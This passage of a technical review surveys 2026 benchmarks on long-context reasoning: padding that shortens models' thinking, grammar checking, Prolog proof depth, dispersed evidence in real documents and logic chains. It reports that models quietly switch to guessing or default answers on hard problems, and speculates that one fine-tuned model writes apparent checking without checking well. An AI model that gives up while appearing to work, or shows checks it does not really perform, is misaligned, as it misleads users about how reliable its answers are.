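Du and colleagues tested a remedy for models that can recite the facts in a long input but not use them. They asked the model to copy out the relevant text, then gave it a new prompt containing only this copy and the question. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 67%. Accuracy also rose without the essays, from 71% to 76%, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input.

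GPT-4o gained less from the method, which added at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER and nothing on one of them at 128,000 tokens. The method also depends on the model copying the right text. Du and colleagues left the smaller open models out of the RULER comparison because those models' failure to copy the right text lowered their scores.

### Padding can make a model think less

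Reasoning models might cope better, since they can restate the problem and check their work before answering. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with a note that this was old data. The text fitted well within the context window of at least some of the models. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, has a window of 256,000 tokens, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*.

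| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Thinking tokens alone | Thinking tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

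When Shakespeare was added to the problems, all five models produced less reasoning and solved fewer problems. Gemini solved only ten fewer out of 400, which could easily be chance, but gpt-oss-120b solved 39 fewer. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave almost the same results in the two models tested.

The models didn't seem confused about the task. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of a related model, Qwen3-32B, they found only brief remarks that the plays were irrelevant. Most of the missing reasoning came after the model's first possible answer. The model used 12% fewer tokens than usual to reach that answer and 36% fewer afterwards, when it would normally check its work.

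Another test shows that the padding itself makes the model more likely to stop. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model finished within those tokens 21% of the time without padding and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding, although it was continuing the same reasoning. It also rated its confidence in the same unfinished reasoning higher with the padding.

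### Does the shorter thinking cause the errors?

In *Reasoning Shift*, the padding clearly causes models to check less and make more mistakes. The paper doesn't establish that the reduced checking causes the extra mistakes, and attempts to restore the missing thinking gave mixed results.

The simplest attempt added a sentence at the end of the reasoning telling the model to wait and check everything again. With the Shakespeare padding still in the context, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3%. Removing the padding before the check raised it to 71.8%, close to the original 72.7%. The check helped more without the padding, but it was also longer in that case. Qwen3.5 improved less, reaching only 69.3% with the padding removed.

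Asking for maximum effort from the start helped Gemma and Qwen3.5 but not gpt-oss-120b, which generated 14% more reasoning text and solved slightly fewer problems. Qwen3.5 improved by almost 3 points with slightly less reasoning text, so extra tokens can't explain its improvement.

The best evidence that shorter thinking doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy comes from Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned it on problems that often followed up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, then tested it on easier maths problems after 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Before fine-tuning, the added text shortened the model's thinking by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards, the model thought for almost its usual length, even with twice as much added text as the most it had seen in training, but its accuracy still fell by 2.3 points. It may have learned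 to write something that looks like checking without checking as well as before.

A model can also think much less without losing much accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer thinking tokens when the question came after an unrelated exchange in the same conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. The model had probably been doing a lot of unnecessary checking.

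Other work suggests that what a model does with its tokens matters more than how many it uses. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares longer and shorter versions of the same solution plan. For reasoning models, length made almost no difference to accuracy, although steps that verified a result were more common in successful attempts. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mostly on questions that a model solves only some of the time, where much shorter and much longer reasoning are both less accurate. Rodionov and colleagues likewise found that padding reduced accuracy mostly on medium and hard problems. I suspect that some of the errors on these problems occur because models check their work less, but padding also seems to make the remaining checks less effective.

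Misleading text differs from padding because it gives the model a wrong idea to follow. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy by as much as it did for models that couldn't reason at length.

### Scores in late 2026

Current models are much better at finding things in very long inputs. In MRCR, a common test, the model must reproduce the reply to one of several similar requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model scored 100% with eight such requests in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in 512,000 to a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*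 (December 2026) reports 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, 125 times the length at which half the models had failed in 2024.

A model that scores well up to its context limit can do worse on longer inputs once that limit is raised. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly perfect results up to 256,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens, and its accuracy declined beyond 256,000.

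It is less clear how much padding still harms reasoning. MRCR is close to the recitation check that Du and colleagues used, and the models they tested often failed problems those models could recite. None of these late-2026 scores compares the same problem with and without padding. The olympiad results from earlier in the year suggest that the effect has become smaller in the best models, since Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare and nothing on the science questions. But gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on the science questions, so the effect had not disappeared from reasoning models. In October, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) also found that models did worse on proofs of the same depth when the context was longer.

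Results also depend on what the model has to do with a long input. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of connections in a network and asks questions about that network. The website Agentpedia gives scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which penalise both missing and wrong items. When the model had to explore the network outwards from a starting point, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. Some of this fall may come from the network growing with the prompt. When the model only had to find the points that led directly to a given point, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

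## Which matters more in today's models: length, number of steps or richness?

In GraphWalks, the network grows with the prompt, so a falling score can't show whether the extra text or the extra connections caused the errors. Padding experiments avoid this problem by adding only irrelevant text, but they can't compare the effect of extra text with that of extra steps or rules. Four benchmarks from 2026 each vary at least two of these factors. Their results seem to conflict, largely because each measures length and depth differently.

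### Checking strings against a grammar

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), gave language models a grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. A tiny grammar shows how the task works:

```
S → X Y
X → P Q
Y → Q P
P → red
Q → blue
```

Each rule replaces the symbol on the left with what is on the right. Starting from S, the rules give X Y, then P Q Q P, and finally "red blue blue red". This grammar can't produce any other string, so the right answer for "blue red red blue" is no.

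The real test used 200 grammars with up to 500 branching rules (rules that replace one symbol with two) and strings of up to 50 symbols. In these grammars a symbol can have many rules, so the solver has to search. The standard exact method goes through every stretch of the string, from short to long, and every place to cut that stretch in two. At each cut, it checks every branching rule to see whether the rule's two symbols can produce the two parts. With R branching rules and a string of ℓ symbols, the number of checks is

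$$R\cdot\frac{\ell^3-\ell}{6}.$$

| Branching rules | Symbols in the string | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,041,250 |
| 500 | 50 | 10,412,500 |

The work grows in proportion to the number of grammar rules, but a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much work. The string takes up little of the prompt, so lengthening it mainly lengthens the solution. A larger grammar makes the problem richer, but it also adds thousands of tokens to the prompt and more steps to the solution.

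Petty and colleagues tested eight models, running the OpenAI ones in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 70% overall, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63% and o4-mini at 59%. The three small open-weight models did no better than guessing. The stronger models were often right on small grammars, but every model was at or below chance as the number of branching rules approached 500. Accuracy also fell towards chance as strings grew, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

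Longer strings also hurt performance more when the grammar was larger. In the study's regression, making the grammar ten times as large added about 10 percentage points to the drop caused by making the string ten times as long.

### Less work on harder problems

A model that followed the exact method would write much more for longer strings. The number of tokens rose at first, but peaked at around a tenth of what the models could have written and then declined. To see what the GPT-4.1 models were doing instead, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify their written reasoning. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from superficial features such as the string's length. The change came at about the length where token use began to fall. GPT-5's labels matched human ones in 83% of the 62 cases the researchers checked,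 so the exact proportions are uncertain.

OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts fell similarly. The researchers infer that these models also switched to guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible, but low token counts alone wouldn't establish it, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without the full search that the cubic formula describes. If it happens on the right derivation of a 50-symbol string, it needs only 99 rule applications to prove that the answer is yes. It can also reject some strings quickly, for example if no rule allows the first symbol to come first. But the models' accuracy would not have fallen so far if they had often found such shortcuts.

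Some models also guessed by giving mostly the same answer. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes to nearly every 50-symbol string, while the full GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings at every length. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, but it could score much higher on a test where that answer is usually right.

Some newer models also use fewer tokens when problems get harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports token use on maths problems at four levels of difficulty. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 79,100 to 54,800. But Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens on the hardest problems than on the easiest across all its attempts, failed or not.

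Coding agents show a related pattern. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) removed features from web applications and asked agents to restore them by studying a working copy whose code they couldn't see. The missing features depended on one another. For example, a user had to log in before creating a board, and create a board before adding a card to it. When the number of missing features rose from one to eight, the success rate fell from 100% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and from 96% to 32% for Claude Opus 5.

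As the number of missing features rose from one to eight, the nine agents went from spending an average of about 35 steps per feature observing the working copy to 8, so the total only doubled. Some of this saving is reasonable, because one look at an application can reveal several features. But if Opus 5 had restored each feature independently with a 96% chance of success, it would have restored all eight in 72% of tasks. Its much lower score suggests that the features were harder to restore together, or that those in longer chains were individually harder. Only 25 tasks had eight missing features, so each one changes the score by 4 percentage points.

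### Proofs up to 22 levels deep

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tests proofs instead of grammars. Its benchmark, ProLong, gives a model facts and rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and asks whether they prove a given statement. A small program about a library shows how such a proof works:

```
can_borrow(P,B) :- in_stock(B), member(P).
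member(P) :- registered(P), paid(P).
paid(P) :- has_receipt(P).
in_stock(atlas).   registered(mia).   has_receipt(mia).
```

The first rule means that person P can borrow book B if the book is in stock and the person is a member. To prove that Mia can borrow the atlas, the solver finds on the last line that the atlas is in stock, then has to show that Mia is a member. Under the second rule, she is a member if she is registered and has paid. Her registration is also a fact, but the solver has to use the third rule to show that she has paid. That rule requires a receipt, which is the last fact needed. The longest chain uses three rules, so the proof has a depth of 3.

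ProLong has 200 questions at each even proof depth from 0 to 22, half of them about provable statements. All eight models were nearly perfect on the shallowest proofs, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 but scoring only 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 came second and was close to chance at depth 22.

As proofs got deeper, many of the models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable. It also correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, but its reasoning mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 and identified the missing fact in 34 of them, judging by the reasoning summaries OpenAI provides. Part of the models' accuracy on deep proofs therefore came from answering "unprovable" by default.

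Depth 20 can require many more than 20 steps, because a rule can have several conditions, and each condition can lead to another rule with several more. The next table shows how quickly a typical program grows with depth. The number of statements to establish comes from the traces of a conventional Prolog solver, which have three lines per statement.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Statements to establish | Input tokens |
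|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

Between depth 10 and depth 20, the number of statements rises almost nineteenfold, to 4,255. To get all of them right half the time, a model would need an error rate of about one in 6,100 statements. GPT-5.5's score at depth 20 is therefore poor evidence that it can't follow 20 steps in a row. In PITA, where depth means the number of states a proof passes through, the same proof would be thousands of steps deep.

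The models also wrote too little to work through proofs of this size. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, although the limit was 64,000. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per statement. Writing more did not guarantee success, as Qwen3.5-27B wrote more as depth increased but often ran out of tokens before answering. Qwen3.6-27B's output peaked around depths 8 to 10 and then declined.

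### Shallow and deep questions about the same program

Deeper proofs in ProLong also come with longer programs, so the main results can't separate the effects of depth and length. In a first regression, length seemed to explain almost everything, but the estimates were unreliable because depth and length were so closely correlated (0.97). The researchers therefore generated 50 new programs with a maximum depth of 10 and asked questions of every even depth about each one, so that depth changed while the program stayed the same.

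They gave these questions to four open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The table compares the models' average accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on the original ones.

| Depth of question | Original program: typical tokens | Original program: accuracy | Shared program, about 2,600 tokens: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
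| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

To answer a question of depth 0, a model only has to check whether a fact is in the program. Making the program about 20 times as long lowered accuracy on these questions by 14 percentage points. Raising the depth from 0 to 10 in the longer programs lowered accuracy by another 17 points. By this measure, program length and depth each account for about half of the original decline between depth 0 and depth 10.

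A regression on the new data also gave comparable effects, with coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth. This means that increasing length by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data, lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 42%, and the same increase in depth lowers them by about 30%. One standard deviation of depth is about 3.4 levels here, and one of length depends on how much the 50 programs happened to differ in size, so the larger coefficient doesn't show that length matters more in general.

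The coefficients also don't isolate length and depth as this report uses the terms. A deeper question about the same program needs many more statements and more facts, so its solution becomes wider and richer as well as deeper. For a shallow question, most of the program is irrelevant, but its rules and facts resemble the relevant ones and compete with them, so the effect of program length isn't an effect of padding. The experiment does show that either a larger program or a deeper question can make these models less accurate when the other factor stays fixed.

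### Evidence scattered through real documents

One of ProLong's questions requires almost the whole program, whereas most of a real document is usually irrelevant to any particular question. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) studied such documents using LURCH, a collection of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. The documents include scientific papers, financial reports, books and long conversations, and range from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

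Qin and colleagues measured three properties of each question besides the document's length. Evidence scope is the share of the document that contains the supporting evidence. Evidence dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If L is the document's length, S the number of tokens of evidence and H the distance from the start of the first piece to the end of the last, then

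$$\text{scope}=\frac{S}{L},\qquad \text{dispersion}=\frac{H-S}{L-S}.$$

Suppose a document has 100,000 tokens and the evidence consists of two 500-token passages, one beginning 10,000 tokens in and the other ending 60,000 tokens in. The scope is 1% and the dispersion is 49,000 ÷ 99,000, or about 0.49. If the passages were adjacent, the dispersion would be zero.

The third property is reasoning depth, in almost the same sense as in the rest of this report. For example, finding out which of two films came out first takes two parallel lookups and then a comparison, so its depth is 2.

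The study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, and used a regression that allowed for differences between models and between sources. The table shows the estimated effect of raising each property from its 25th to its 75th percentile within each source. The last two columns show how much a similar increase in document length lowers performance when the property is low and when it is high.

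| Property | Change in score | Cost of extra length when low | Cost of extra length when high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | −1.7 points | – | – |
| Evidence scope | −2.1 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 points | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

All these effects are small, at about one to two points. Extra length lowered scores more when the evidence was broad or widely dispersed. For reasoning depth, the difference between the last two columns could easily be chance. The effects also varied by model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with a larger scope.

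Several moderate demands together may lower scores more than one extreme demand. The 164 questions that were above average for their source on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored about 5 points below what was normal for their source and model. Questions that were extreme on one property and unremarkable on the others scored about 3 points below. Both estimates are uncertain, and adding the separate effects of the three properties predicted most of the pattern.

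Qin and colleagues define scope in such a way that adding irrelevant text to a document lowers its scope, because the same evidence becomes a smaller share of the whole. Their length estimate holds scope fixed, so it compares documents in which the evidence grows in proportion to the text. Padding experiments keep the amount of evidence fixed, so their results aren't directly comparable with this estimate.

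The depth estimates rest on uncertain measurements. Two AI models independently reconstructed the reasoning behind each answer, and they agreed on its depth in only 65.6% of cases. Qin and colleagues used the depths from one of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Random errors in measuring a factor usually make it look less important than it is. For sources that didn't already mark the evidence, the researchers also kept only questions that a model could answer from the extracted evidence in all three attempts. This removed questions that were hard to reason about even in a short text, which probably reduced the apparent effect of depth further.

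These are also only associations, so a question with dispersed evidence may be harder for some other reason, such as a more complicated subject. Knowing which source a question came from improved predictions of the score far more than knowing its length, scope, dispersion and depth.

### Why 128 steps can be easier than ten

Small models can apparently follow chains far longer than any in ProLong. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models rules of the form "If X₀ then X₁" and "If X₁ then X₂", with random names in place of the Xs. Given that the first item was true, the models had to determine whether the last one was. At 128 steps, 14 of the 16 models still got at least 95% right, while two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% and 85%.

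Irrelevant rules caused somewhat more trouble. When the chain had only four steps and the researchers added up to 128 rules about other items, seven models fell below 95% at some point. The lowest score was 65%, from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with 64 irrelevant rules. A four-step chain with 128 irrelevant rules is useful to compare with a clean 128-step chain because it has about as many rules. For these models, picking out a few relevant rules seems to have been slightly harder than using every rule in a long chain.

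The models did worst on contradictions. Islam and colleagues gave them a five-step chain and a statement that one of the items in the middle was false. The chain implied that the item was true, so they counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The seven models without special reasoning training almost never gave this answer, while the nine reasoning models gave it between 8% and 73% of the time. They conclude that contradictions were associated with far more failures than long chains or irrelevant rules.

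The samples are small. Most scores for the chains and irrelevant rules are based on 20 problems each, so one mistake lowers a score by 5 points, and a score of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy between 76% and 99%. Most of the reasoning models' scores on contradictions are based on 40 problems each, and one is based on only seven. The researchers also stopped increasing the difficulty for most models once accuracy fell below 95%.

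Default answers are a more serious problem. The correct answer was always "True" for clean chains and for chains with irrelevant rules, and never "True" for contradictions. A program that always printed "True" would have scored 100% on the first two tests and zero on the third. Gemma 3 27B got these scores, at least at the largest sizes of the first two tests. It could write no more than 128 tokens, too few to write out a 128-step chain. It may have followed the chain internally, or it may have answered "True" by default, and the results fit both explanations.

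"True" isn't clearly a wrong answer to the contradiction problems either. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, and the prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflicted. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their result shows that many models complete the chain without flagging the conflict, which matters to anyone who gives a model documents that contradict each other. The result is weaker evidence that the models failed to detect the conflict.

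These results don't contradict ProLong's, because the two benchmarks use "step" differently. A clean chain of 128 steps has 128 rules and one fact, while a typical ProLong program of depth 10 has 95 rules and 268 facts in random order. Each rule in the clean chain has one condition, so the solver only has to remember the latest item. In ProLong, the solver also has to remember which conditions are still open and which object belongs in which place. Half of ProLong's statements are unprovable, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

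Shuffling may also explain part of the difference. Islam and colleagues' example lists the rules in the order the solver needs them, and shuffling the sentences made McPheat and colleagues' long position stories much harder. A fairer test of whether branching causes ProLong's difficulty would change only the number of conditions per rule and keep the number of rules, their order and the balance of answers the same.

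### Which comparisons are fair?

Tokens, steps and rules have no common unit, so any ranking of these factors depends on how much of each the researcher adds. In the main LURCH results, scope had the largest estimated effect and depth came third. But in 8 of the 17 sources, the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth were the same, so those sources contributed nothing to the depth estimate. In the other nine, depth came first at 3.0 points, ahead of scope at 2.7, length at 2.1 and dispersion at 0.8. Both rankings used the same model and data, and differed only in which questions were averaged.

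The same problem affects a study of translation between invented languages. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models a grammar for two languages and a sentence to translate. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew and less sharply as the sentences got longer. However, the grammars ranged from 25 rules to almost 10,000, while the sentences ranged only from 3 to 50 words. A larger grammar also lists more vocabulary, and one of GPT-5's most common errors was choosing the wrong word from the target language, so the difficulty may have come from looking up words in a long list rather than from more complex grammar.

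The choice of score can also make one factor look more important. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses results from CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles that varies the number of statements, the difficulty of the puzzle and the share of relevant statements. It finds that the number of statements reduced efficiency most. But efficiency falls when a model writes more tokens, and even a perfect solver would have to write more for a longer puzzle. Ranking the factors by their effect on accuracy alone might have given a different order.

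Comparisons within one task are safer than comparisons across benchmarks. If the same model answers questions about the same program and does worse on the deeper ones, the length of the program can't be the reason. Researchers can also compare two models on the same problems, or ask which of two realistic changes would help a user more, such as removing half the documents from a prompt or splitting a question into two simpler ones. They can't fairly compare 128 steps in one benchmark with 20 levels in another, or conclude from a larger coefficient for length that length matters more than depth everywhere.

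A known method for solving a task can sometimes provide a common unit for length and richness. By the formula for checking strings against a grammar, a 50-symbol string with 50 branching rules and a 23-symbol string with 500 branching rules both take about a million checks. If a model did much worse on one of these than on the other, the amount of work the exact method requires couldn't explain the difference. The comparison depends on that method, though, and the two might take different amounts of work for a model that solved the problem in another way.
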